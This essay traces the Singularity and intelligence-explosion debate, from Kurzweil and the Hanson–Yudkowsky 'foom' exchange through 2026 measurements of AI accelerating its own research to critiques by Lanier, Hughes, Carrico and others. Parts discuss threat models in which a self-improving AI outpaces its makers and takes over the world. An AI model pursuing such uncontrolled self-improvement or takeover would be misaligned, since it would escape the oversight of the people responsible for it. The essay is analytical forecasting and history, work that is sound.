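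Kurzweil dated the Singularity to 2045, and he used the word differently from Yudkowsky. On his lower estimate, a brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform 10²⁶. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. A trillion dollars would then buy a billion such machines, so spending that much each year would add a billion times the capacity of all human brains annually.

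That year depends on Kurzweil's choice of a billionfold as his threshold. If the capacity added each year doubles annually, a threshold of a thousandfold would have put the Singularity about 20 years earlier. The shape of the curve gives no reason to prefer either date, because an exponential curve has no bend where it suddenly turns upwards. It looks flat on the left and steep on the right wherever the graph ends.

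Kurzweil also expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029, and he and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the sixteen years between then and 2045, his date for the Singularity. Kurzweil focused on total computing capacity, to which the first human-level machines would add very little, while Yudkowsky asked how those machines would change the pace of research.

### A chain reaction of improvements

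Yudkowsky took the arithmetic for his strong claim from nuclear fission, in which a splitting atom releases neutrons that split other atoms. If each improvement to a mind triggers on average *k* further improvements of similar size, one improvement leads to *k* in the next round, *k*² in the round after that, and so on.

If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9 more (*k* = 0.9), the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 improvements, and progress dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone yields about 117 improvements, and the total by then is nearly 1,300. An observer might not notice the difference early on, since the two chains yield about 0.6 and 1.6 improvements in the fifth round. Physicists can calculate *k* for a lump of uranium, but nobody knew how to calculate it for minds, so Yudkowsky's claim that it would exceed 1 was a judgement.

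The model also leaves out how long each round takes. When *k* is 1.1, the size of a round doubles about every seven rounds. That takes a week if a round lasts a day, but seven years if each round lasts a year because it requires building a new computer chip or waiting for a long experiment.

Above all, improvements may get harder to find, an objection Hanson had raised to Good's argument in 1998. Suppose *k* starts at 1.1 but falls by 1 per cent with every round. It drops below 1 after the tenth round, which yields about 1.65 improvements, and the process ends after about 35 improvements in total. But *k* could also rise, if a smarter mind found ideas that its predecessor could not.

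Economists now put both effects into their models of AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives removing duplicated text from training data as an example of an easy gain that researchers have already used up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a "reproduction number", like the one for an epidemic, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. In this model, a self-amplifying process can be under way before anyone sees progress speed up. Progress can also be very fast without amplifying itself, for example because a company has hired more people. So researchers can't tell from speed alone whether *k* is above 1.

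### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson approached the question as an economist, by estimating how fast the human economy had grown over its whole history. He found long periods of fairly steady growth separated by sudden jumps in the growth rate. While people lived by hunting, their numbers doubled roughly every 250,000 years. Once they farmed, the economy doubled about every 1,000 years, and with industry it doubled about every 15. Before humans, the largest animal brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years.

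Hanson thought another jump in the economy's growth rate was likely. The last two had multiplied it by about 250 and 65. A jump of similar size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months, though Hanson gave a range of a week to a month. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year.

He also suggested uploaded minds, or "brain emulations", as the cause. The supply of workers has always grown slowly because children take decades to raise, but emulations could multiply as fast as factories could make computers to run them.

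Two jumps are very few to base a forecast on, and the older growth rates are partly guesswork because there are no economic records from the Stone Age. Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected changes faster than anything in history. They disagreed mainly about whether one project would get far ahead of everyone else or the whole economy would speed up together.

### One project or many

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008 about how fast superintelligence would arrive, with guest posts from Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and later material in more than 700 pages. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for the sound of an AI suddenly improving itself.

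Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks an investor for millions of dollars. UberTool has found a set of tools that each help improve the others. It plans to sell almost nothing, keep its best tools to itself and use them to make better ones, emerging only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

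The closest real case to UberTool that Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to help people develop better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals a system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had understood the most powerful invention of the century long before his rivals, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson didn't think a few more insights would have saved the project. Most tools need thousands of small improvements, usually from a large community of makers and users. He asked why, if UberTool wasn't plausible, a small team of AIs that improves itself and takes over the world would be.

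Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough. His tools helped people type, draw and share documents, but they did not change the human brains that did the team's thinking. If a tool instantly does tasks that used to take a fifth of a team's time, the team works only 1.25 times as fast. An AI that rewrote its own program would improve the part that does the thinking.

Yudkowsky also pointed to two earlier takeovers. The first molecule to copy itself left descendants across the planet, with no surviving rivals. Much later, humans built cities and spacecraft with brains only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Evolution had kept selecting in its usual slow way and had apparently not met steeply diminishing returns on the path from ape to human, so he saw no reason to expect a limit just above the human level. Unlike a brain, an AI could also acquire thousands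 of times more hardware in an afternoon.

Hanson, by contrast, thought humans had succeeded because they could share what they learned and build on it, accumulating useful knowledge over many generations. He thought an AI would need an enormous amount of such knowledge, which no single clever design would supply. He therefore admired Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's staff had been typing common-sense facts into a computer since 1984. He also thought even a very capable AI would do better to trade with the rest of the world than to make everything itself.

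Hanson listed about fifteen factors that widen or narrow the gap between competitors, to find out how far a leader might pull ahead. The gap grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when past wins make the next one easier. It shrinks when firms buy from one another or share technical standards, and when information leaks. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He focused mostly on this factor, and Hanson wasn't sure he understood it.

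Hanson gave most weight to how easily innovations leaked to competitors. Early life had eliminated its rivals, but the first farmers and factory owners had gained much less of a lead because their neighbours could see what they were doing and copy it. He took this as a good sign for the next transition.

Yudkowsky's boldest argument was that when a mind's output feeds directly into its own design, progress should either peter out or become extremely fast. For growth to stay steady and slow enough for people to follow, new ideas would have to get harder at almost exactly the right rate, and he considered that an unlikely coincidence. The chain-reaction model does behave this way if *k* stays constant. But if each round is slow because it requires a new data centre, people can watch a self-amplifying process for years.

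### What each man accepted as evidence

Hanson wanted to use ideas that had already worked on familiar cases. Economists had tested their accounts of innovation and competition on thousands of firms, so he trusted them more than any theory invented for AI. Past cases of small teams suddenly gaining power by improving their own tools would have supported Yudkowsky's view, but Hanson couldn't think of any.

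Yudkowsky accepted this sort of reasoning when the new case resembles the old ones. For example, a student who wants to know when she will finish her thesis should ask how long other students took. He didn't think it worked for the first machine able to redesign itself, because the human brain had been a fixed part of every case in the economists' records. He preferred to reason about causes and predict only roughly what they would lead to. He also asked why hunting, farming and industry belonged in one series, though Hanson could have asked the same about the origin of life and the human brain.

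By the end, Hanson and Yudkowsky understood each other better but had hardly changed their positions. They debated publicly at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, and two years later Yudkowsky restated his case in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He wrote that the central unknown was the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Hanson had raised a similar question in 1998.

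### Who built the machines

Hanson's description of who would build advanced AI has proved much more accurate than Yudkowsky's. Several rich companies have spent billions of dollars on the huge models that are the strongest AI systems of 2026, and no small project has suddenly left the rest behind. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. Between March 2025 and March 2026, the highest score rose by about 14 points, from 144.6 to 158.6. Google DeepMind took the record from OpenAI on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI took it back 23 days later. Each time, the new leader was ahead by only two or three points, equivalent to a few months' progress. These scores cover only public releases, and companies also have unreleased models.

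Hanson has so far been wrong about brain emulations. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and software designed from scratch arrived first, as Yudkowsky had expected.

The evidence on knowledge and design is more mixed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published model designs and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their models were far smaller than those of the leading companies, where the balance could be different. The result fits Hanson's view that a mind needs a great deal of content. But the models learned this content from existing text using a general method, whereas Lenat's staff had typed in the facts. Yudkowsky had criticised the hope of building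 a mind out of neural networks that nobody understood, but the companies did more or less that.

Kurzweil's emphasis on computing power also looks good, since these methods needed far more of it than anyone could afford in 2008. His strong claim has done less well. Even when progress on a measure is smooth, it may not be possible to predict from it when AI will be able to do a particular thing, and Yudkowsky said in November 2026 that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve.

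### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

In 2008 the feedback loop was hypothetical. AI now writes code, designs experiments and helps to train its successors, and the evaluation group METR has tried to measure the effect. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

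If that is right, the researchers themselves must be working much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If the two had contributed equally, doubling the total rate of progress while computing power grows at its old rate would require methods to improve three times as fast. But researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, making three times the discoveries with the same computers takes nine times the labour (3²). Cotra guessed that the true figure was now about ten, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally estimated about twelve.

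According to Cotra's subtitle, a naive extrapolation "implies superintelligence within a year" if the acceleration compounds. But the measured doubling could also be a single step up to a faster steady pace, and one year of data can't distinguish the two. There is some evidence for a step. When METR included models from all developers, progress was only 1.4 times as fast as before. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong commentator nostalgebraist (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. AI agents were too weak at the time to explain the speedup. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asked why this wasn't the same change arriving later. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had likewise attributed the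 faster progress on three of its four measures to reasoning models.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

On 22 November, OpenAI released a second set of figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the results for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The models' average prediction error, called log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.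 If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 17 per cent a year in the second.

The sevenfold change is dramatic, but it starts from an unusually low rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that the measure had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 is obviously much more capable. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period had come from later stages of training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggested that the company had failed to scale up the first stage of training for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. That would explain the timing without any help from AI, though AI may still have helped.

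It is also unclear why the measures disagree. OpenAI's prediction error broke sharply from its trend, but two broader indexes of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively suggested on 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most direct test of whether AI can do research. It gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding program ran them, so that coding skill wouldn't affect the score. To match the best human attempt on each problem, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing power (a 2.3-fold advantage, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a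 thirtieth as much.

By this measure, the leading models' efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. However, the quality of their final results doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both findings come from the same experiments, so whether the feedback loop looks explosive or ordinary depends on which one a forecaster cites.

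TasteVal also gives the researcher a problem that comes with a score. In November, METR gave models a vaguer task by asking them to invent new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were improving very quickly at work that a computer can check, but choosing what to work on still seemed to depend on people. If so, Engelbart's difficulty has returned in a milder form, because the tools now do much of the thinking but the part left to people limits the rest.

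Computing power could be another such part. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the answer depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. If it can't, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of computers will spend most of their time waiting to use them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds that diminishing returns alone would probably not prevent an explosion, but that a shortage of computing power might if experiments have to grow along with the models. In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues roughly calculated in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself (in the terms of the chain reaction, *k* was below 1), though it seemed to be strengthening.

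Yudkowsky had thought steady growth near that boundary would be an unlikely coincidence, but AI has now improved for years at a pace people can follow. He could answer that AI does not yet improve itself in a closed loop, because humans still choose the problems and factories still take years to build. That answer is fair, but it means the years since 2008 have not tested his claim about a machine that improves itself without those limits.

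They also haven't settled whether one project could get far ahead of the others. If two companies are level and one starts to improve twice as fast, after a year the slower one will need another year to reach the same point. Hanson expected leaks to close such gaps, and companies now work hard to prevent them. Anthropic said that its redactions were meant to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers", and its researchers use models that nobody outside the company has, much as UberTool planned to keep its tools to itself. Even so, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's prediction record twelve days after OpenAI published its own, though a curve reveals little about the methods behind it. If nostalgebraist is right that the two companies went through the same speed-up, the second did so about a year after the first.

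## How outsiders and fellow transhumanists received the movement, 2000 to 2012

Hanson rejected Yudkowsky's forecast but spent weeks answering it in detail, which few other critics did. Between 2000 and 2012, people who encountered the Singularitarians often asked why anyone would believe their claims, and less often whether the claims were true. Both are fair questions, but they call for different evidence. If someone makes a forecast because he enjoys playing the prophet, that is a reason to trust him less, but it doesn't show whether the forecast is wrong.

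### Religion in disguise

Jaron Lanier, the American computer scientist who popularised the term "virtual reality", published an early attack, "One Half of a Manifesto", in 2000. He gave the name "cybernetic totalism" to the beliefs, common among his colleagues, that people are only patterns of information and that computers would soon become powerful enough to transform or replace human life, perhaps around 2020. Lanier called this an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world, and thought it shared a sense of historical destiny with some of the worst political ideologies.

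His best argument was about software. Engineers had made processors exponentially faster for decades, but programs had become slower and more bloated, and still broke easily. A computer as powerful as a brain is no use without a program to match, and nothing like Moore's law was improving programs. This was a good objection to the forecasts in 2000, especially to Kurzweil's, because he took his dates from the price of computing power. It is much weaker now, because developers learned to train programs on data instead of writing them line by line, and these programs improved as computers got faster.

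The best-known comparison of the Singularity with religion comes from the Scottish science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod, who described it as "the Rapture for nerds" in his 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*. Many American evangelicals expect a Rapture in which Christ lifts believers to heaven and leaves everyone else behind. In the Singularity equivalent, people who know about computers upload their minds in time and the rest of humanity misses out.

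John Horgan quoted the joke in June 2008 in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine that had given most of an issue to the Singularity. He called the Singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one, and told engineers to work on poverty, climate change and nuclear weapons instead of escapist fantasies. He also argued that nobody could copy a mind into a computer without knowing the "neural code", the rules by which electrical pulses in the brain become perceptions and memories. Neuroscientists did not know it, and he saw little sign that they would find it soon. This is a strong objection to uploading, which still hasn't happened, but a weak one to AI in general, because the developers of language models never needed to know how a brain stores a memory.

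Horgan remains critical in a later column, *The Singularity Cult*. He complains that billionaires expect the public to take their science-fiction fantasies seriously and pay for them through taxes, while AI harms people alive now.

Most Singularitarians rejected the comparison angrily. Hughes quotes a defence from Wikipedia that he presumed one of them had written. It lists the differences: the Singularity would have natural causes, people would bring it about, nobody could be sure how it would turn out, and unbelievers would suffer no revenge. Kurzweil made a joke of the comparison, and his 2005 book includes a picture of him as a street prophet with a sign. The Mormon Transhumanist Association gladly accepted it. In a 2006 document, its members matched the Singularity with the Millennium of Mormon teaching. They wrote that both were closer than critics thought, would change minds and bodies,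 might extend life indefinitely, and would come about partly through human work.

An anonymous commenter called "Utilitarian" gave a better reply in 2007 on the blog of Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism. Utilitarian argued that people take both homeopathic remedies and antibiotics to get well, so their motive isn't evidence of which one works. The commenter granted that Singularitarians and religious believers shared some motives, but concluded that "analysis of substance seems unavoidable".

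The record of past predictions is a better guide to a forecast's reliability than the forecaster's motives. In February 2026 an essay published by the Social Science Research Council pointed to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which somebody expected an apocalypse. The list is a reason to distrust people who name dates, although it could never include a correct prediction of human extinction. The technology writer Kevin Kelly suspected that fear of death influenced some forecasts. He noticed in 2007 that most people who predict an electronic escape from death expect it within their own lifetimes. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948 and took great care of his health, would be 97 in 2045. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute checked Kelly's idea against 95 dated predictions of AI and found little support for it. But they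 also found that more than a third of the predictors put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in, which is another reason to doubt such predictions.

### Hughes on millennialism

The most careful version of the religious comparison came from inside transhumanism. Hughes, then a director of the World Transhumanist Association, presented it in the talk *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases* at the 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risks (Hughes, 2008). It also appeared in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, Hughes's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, eds., 2008).

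Millennialism is the belief that a sudden transformation will soon end the present order and bring a perfected world. Hughes found it in medieval peasant revolts, in Chinese risings led by men who claimed to be the next Buddha, and in communism and fascism, which promised the same thing in the name of science or the nation. Christian theologians distinguish three types according to what people can do about it, and he extended them to politics:

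| Type | Belief | Hughes's secular example |
|---|---|---|
| Premillennialism | Life gets worse until a power beyond human control ends the old order | Marxists who expected capitalism to destroy itself |
| Amillennialism | The new order has already begun in some institution or movement | Foreign communists who took Stalin's or Mao's regime for a paradise |
| Post-millennialism | People must bring the new order about through their own achievements | Leninists, who thought history needed a revolutionary vanguard |

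Hughes identified four errors that come with this way of thinking. The first two, which he called manic and depressive, are being too sure of paradise and being too sure of ruin. The third is fatalism, the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome, which is common among premillennialists. A Christian who expects the Tribulations on a fixed date can save souls in the meantime but can't change the date. The fourth is messianism, the belief that one person, group or project has a unique role in securing the good outcome. Unlike fatalists, messianic movements think people can affect the outcome, but they give that role to only a few.

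Hughes used Kurzweil as his example of the manic error and Joy as his example of the depressive one. He observed that they agreed about which technologies were coming and when, and disagreed only about the outcome. In 2005 Kurzweil and Joy jointly condemned scientists for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which they regarded as a recipe for a weapon. By 2006, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health had used that genome to make an experimental vaccine. Kurzweil and Joy had given this benefit little weight, though the vaccine doesn't prove that publication was safe, since a weapon-maker could still use the published genome.

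Hughes thought fear of the end of the world could be useful, and his example was the "millennium bug". Old programs stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 many would have read the year as 1900. Some people bought guns and generators, but governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and almost nothing went wrong. Hughes credited the fear with some of this success, but admitted that they may not have spent the right amount. The case is hard to judge, because countries that spent much less also had few problems.

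He also denied that finding one of these errors settles anything. Extreme anxiety was an accurate response in October 1962, when American and Soviet leaders came close to nuclear war over Cuba, and fatalism would be accurate if two neutron stars collided nearby. He recommended a "historically informed cognitive therapy" in which people who study catastrophes ask whether their preferred view of history is making them ignore other explanations. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, found this advice easy to adopt. In *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, Cannon (2008) read the darker prophecies of scripture as warnings that people should work to prove wrong.

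The diagnosis fits some Singularitarians much better than others. Hughes wrote that most of them saw technology as moving forward by itself, despite wars, bans or blunders. That describes Kurzweil, whose curves continued unbroken through two world wars and the Depression, but not Yudkowsky, who in 2000 wouldn't call people "Singularitarians" merely for expecting a Singularity, and who later thought the default outcome was everyone's death. In the theologians' terms, he was closer to a pessimistic post-millennialist.

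In 2012 Hughes wrote that his 2008 chapter had classed Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute as the "messianic" version of the movement, and he called their plan to build a machine that would protect humanity from other machines "a form of magical thinking". The chapter describes messianism at length but doesn't name the institute, so the application of the label to the institute dates from the 2012 article.

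The suspicion of messianism was reasonable. In January 2002 Yudkowsky had told his mailing list that he acted from no selfish motive, and when Goertzel suggested that people deceive themselves about such things, Yudkowsky answered that he had spent years removing the self-deception. Even Utilitarian, who defended the institute's aims, thought this combination of extreme ability, altruism and freedom from bias was among Yudkowsky's "most suspect claims". The accusation was about the people, though, and its relevance to their work depended on whether a handful of researchers could design a safe superintelligence before anyone else built an unsafe one. Legg had said in 2008, without discussing anybody's psychology, that they probably couldn't, and they did not design one.

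The charge of "magical thinking" is harder to defend. Magical thinking means expecting a result without a mechanism, and Yudkowsky had a mechanism in mind, an AI that improves itself. He also had an account of what its goal should be, though there were large gaps in both. Trying to control the goals of such a machine is ordinary engineering if the machine is possible, and if it isn't, both the plan and the fear that inspired it are pointless.

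More practically, Hughes complained that millennialists neglect politics. They either wait for history to take its course or rely on their own group to save everyone, instead of trying to change the law. This was true of the early Singularitarians, who planned to evade regulation of AI. Yudkowsky later campaigned for an international halt to AI development, which requires the kind of politics they had scorned. By 2013 Hughes was also considering the drawbacks of a political solution. Police action across borders against unsafe AI would resemble the efforts against weapons of mass destruction that had led to the invasion of Iraq. Switches that could cut off parts of the internet might contain a dangerous program, but they would also help governments like China's censor their citizens.

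On fatalism, UBC's recent *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who believe divine forces control the apocalypse are less willing to support measures to prevent it. This agrees with Hughes on premillennialists, but it gives no reason to expect passivity from people who think engineers will cause the disaster.

Hughes warned in 2008 that anyone who sorts the world into friends and enemies of the Millennium may come to see violence as a duty. In 2012 he was puzzled that so few Singularitarians who feared AI had done more than give a couple of dollars to research. He suggested this was because they had not grown up with guns, saw the computer as their tool for changing things, and rarely lived near one another. The violence he reported came from the movement's opponents. In 2011 a loose alliance of anarchist groups in Europe and Latin America claimed responsibility for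 shooting a nuclear-engineering executive, attacking scientists and trying to bomb nanotechnology laboratories. The groups feared gray goo and mind control, and they listed Thiel and the Singularity Institute among dozens of targets.

### The political objection

Carrico, who taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to Singularitarians as bad for democracy. *A Superlative Schema* set out the argument on 26 October 2007 (Carrico, 2007). Hughes and Bostrom's Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies republished it the next day as *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (Carrico, 2007).

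He started from an old problem in theology. God is supposed to know everything, to be able to do anything, and to be perfectly good, and theologians have never managed to make the three fit together. A being that can do anything, for example, seems unable to know in advance what it will do. Carrico thought futurists had taken over these three attributes and made them sound like engineering targets:

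| Attribute of God | Futurists' goal | Ordinary counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing everything | Superintelligence | Well-founded belief in science, law and ethics |
| Being able to do anything | Superhuman capacities, above all a very long life | Health care, and choices people freely consent to |
| Perfect goodness | Superabundance | Public investment, enterprise and shared problem-solving |

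According to Carrico, each goal in the middle column gets its emotional force from the left column and all its practical meaning from the right. People who say they want superlongevity are moved by the thought of never dying, but anything they could do about it is medicine. The religious feeling does harm by turning attention away from the people a technology affects, who should decide together how to use it, and towards an elite who claim to know where history is going. Carrico (2007) insisted elsewhere on his blog that this could happen even when nobody intended anything undemocratic.

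He knew he was attacking a very small group. In the P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, he explains that the group was useful because it was so extreme, and showed in concentrated form an irrationality he also saw in mainstream talk about global development. In the 2020s, the critics who coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for transhumanism and six related movements, made a similar connection, but they were writing about far more powerful people.

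Michael Anissimov, a Singularitarian blogger, replied that superlongevity, superintelligence and superabundance perfectly summarized what he wanted, and asked how to achieve them. Carrico (2009), in *Achievement of Superlative Futurology*, answered that they were not the sort of thing anyone achieves. This is a mistake about superintelligence in Bostrom's or Good's sense. There is no contradiction in a machine being much better than people at science, even if there may be one in its knowing everything, and such a machine could be dangerous without being all-powerful.

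Lincoln Cannon agreed with Carrico that exaggerated and absolute goals were nonsense. But in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies* (Cannon, 2009), he denied that transhumanism depended on them. A writer for The New Atlantis, who like Carrico opposed transhumanism, thought the cult comparison was mostly wrong. The writer said Carrico's constant talk of "Robot Cultists" made him sound "as insular as his targets".

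### "Utilitarian" answers Carrico

Utilitarian's ten-point reply to Carrico is unusual because it separates objections to the movement's claims from objections to its members. Utilitarian first conceded that literal immortality and an end to all scarcity were radically unlikely, and that nanotechnology enthusiasts paid too little attention to politics. Transhumanists, Utilitarian agreed, gave too little weight to mainstream scientists' doubts and underestimated how much of the important work would happen in ordinary companies, universities and government laboratories. Utilitarian also acknowledged that some of them, including Goertzel and Voss, had made extreme claims about AI for years and been visibly wrong. Goertzel had once estimated that he could create a Singularity for about $5 million, which Utilitarian called ridiculous.

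Utilitarian conceded little about superintelligence itself. The estimates behind Utilitarian's own efforts already allowed for AI's poor history and computer scientists' mixed opinions, so another person's disbelief was no reason to change them without a new argument. A period in which each improvement helps a machine make the next did not seem to Utilitarian a religious idea.

Carrico refused to discuss whether or when superintelligence might arrive until its advocates knew what "intelligent" meant. Yet in the same reply he put the chance of such an AI close to zero, whether people built it on purpose or it evolved from computer viruses, and gave no reasons for this estimate. He also left little room for correction. In his 26 October post, he had written that critics who denied the relevance of his politics were probably unserious, and that those who disapproved of his politics were probably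 reactionaries. Utilitarian, who was not a libertarian and agreed with him on many points but thought he was wrong about AI, was neither unserious nor a reactionary.

Another commenter, who had once admired Yudkowsky, described losing faith as the group's view of AI changed. AI was first going to be humanity's successor, which the commenter had found noble, and then it was going to save everyone from death. Now it was the main threat, and the group's task was to prove mathematically that an AI would be safe. The commenter found it convenient that someone who says he can't reveal his method until it is safe never has to produce anything. But Yudkowsky said he had stopped in 2002 because he didn't know how to build a safe AI, which is a less flattering but better explanation.

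The same commenter worried about fanaticism, and quoted Bertrand Russell's advice to act only on what is probably true if a mistake would be utterly disastrous. Russell was thinking of people who burned heretics. Utilitarian objected that the rule would forbid donating to malaria or cancer research and nearly all political action, since the chance that one person's efforts change a policy is almost always closer to 0.00001 than to 0.51. Russell's rule is sensible when the action would hurt someone, but a long shot is harmless when failure costs only a donation. The rule would count against Bostrom's 2002 proposal to use force against countries that refuse to control nanotechnology, but not against paying a philosopher to think about AI.

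Carrico had that kind of policy in mind when he complained that talk of existential risk had come to resemble talk of the "war on terror", and that it encouraged authoritarian police power. He did not object to democratic discussion of such risks. His warning is about how people might use the claims, and it would apply with more force if the claims were true.

Utilitarian thought the institute could succeed only if it attracted much more of the world's best talent, in which case Yudkowsky's own contribution would hardly matter. Utilitarian eventually wanted better judges and offered to help pay for a professional survey of AI researchers' opinions, like those climate scientists had conducted. Katja Grace and others later carried out surveys of roughly this kind.

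### The contest for the board in 2009

The political quarrel reached the World Transhumanist Association. According to Hughes, in 2009 "the libertarians and Singularitarians" campaigned to take over its board, pushed out the left and brought in allies such as Patri Friedman, who wanted to found independent cities at sea. He wrote that Thiel's money had since helped them dominate organised transhumanism, although his own member surveys had suggested that most transhumanists leaned left.

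Hughes had run the association, belonged to the side that lost, and wrote his account three years later as head of a rival institute. He gives no vote counts and doesn't explain how a minority won. The winners might have said that they persuaded more people to vote. Libertarians and Singularitarians also didn't form a single party. Yudkowsky's institute took Thiel's money, but its fears about AI don't follow from a belief in free markets, and they are awkward for anyone who wants companies to do as they please.

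Hughes explained the alliance by saying that the two sets of ideas fit together. If the Singularity is inevitable and will end poverty, governments don't need to redistribute wealth. His later survey of his institute's readers only partly supports this. In the results he reported in 2013, 40 per cent of technoprogressives, the group he belonged to, were indifferent or opposed to Singularitarianism, as were a third of all transhumanists. But 58 per cent of radical leftists supported it, compared with 45 per cent of everyone else. He suggested that people on the revolutionary left were already used to the idea of a sudden break with the old order.

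### Speculation presented as urgent

In "If and Then", a 2007 paper in the journal *NanoEthics*, the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized arguments that treat a possible future as an expected one without giving evidence for it. An author starts by claiming that if engineers develop some ability, society will face a grave problem, and ends by asking what people should do about the problem today, as if it were on its way. The paper is mainly about human enhancement, but Nordmann meant the criticism to apply to speculation about other new technologies. He thought that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who devote it to incredible futures have less for the technologies that laboratories are developing.

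Suppose a disaster needs five things to happen in turn, and each has a 60 per cent chance once the ones before it have happened. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. A reader who accepts each step but forgets the "if" may finish the essay thinking that the disaster will probably happen.

Rebecca Roache, a philosopher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, replied in the same journal in 2008. She argued that a ban on speculation would leave people without guidance until a technology had arrived, and that a question should be judged by the value of thinking about it, not by how certain it is to arise. She is surely right on the figures above, because an 8 per cent chance of human extinction would deserve a great deal of attention. Nordmann's point still holds as a demand that authors state the 8 per cent. Bostrom had at least tried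 to give a probability for existential risk in general, though he offered no calculation for his "25 per cent".

Nordmann's objection was a claim about priorities, and it doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible or harmless. Its strength depended on how remote the technology was. In 2007 most AI researchers would have agreed with him that it was very remote.

### Scientists' doubts

Douglas Hofstadter took the subject more seriously than most scientists of his standing. In April 2000 he organised a public discussion at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100, with Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy on the panel. He told *American Scientist* early in 2007 that Kurzweil's and Moravec's books were "an intimate mixture of rubbish and good ideas", and that the two were very hard to separate because both men were clever. He disliked the future they described and hoped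 it was a long way off.

Hofstadter later revised this uncertain view. In a 2023 interview he said that the abilities of the new language models had shaken some of his deepest beliefs about the mind, and that he was now terrified that AI would soon leave humanity far behind. He changed his mind because machines had begun to do things he had expected to remain out of their reach for a very long time, not because he had found the Singularitarians' arguments better than he had thought.

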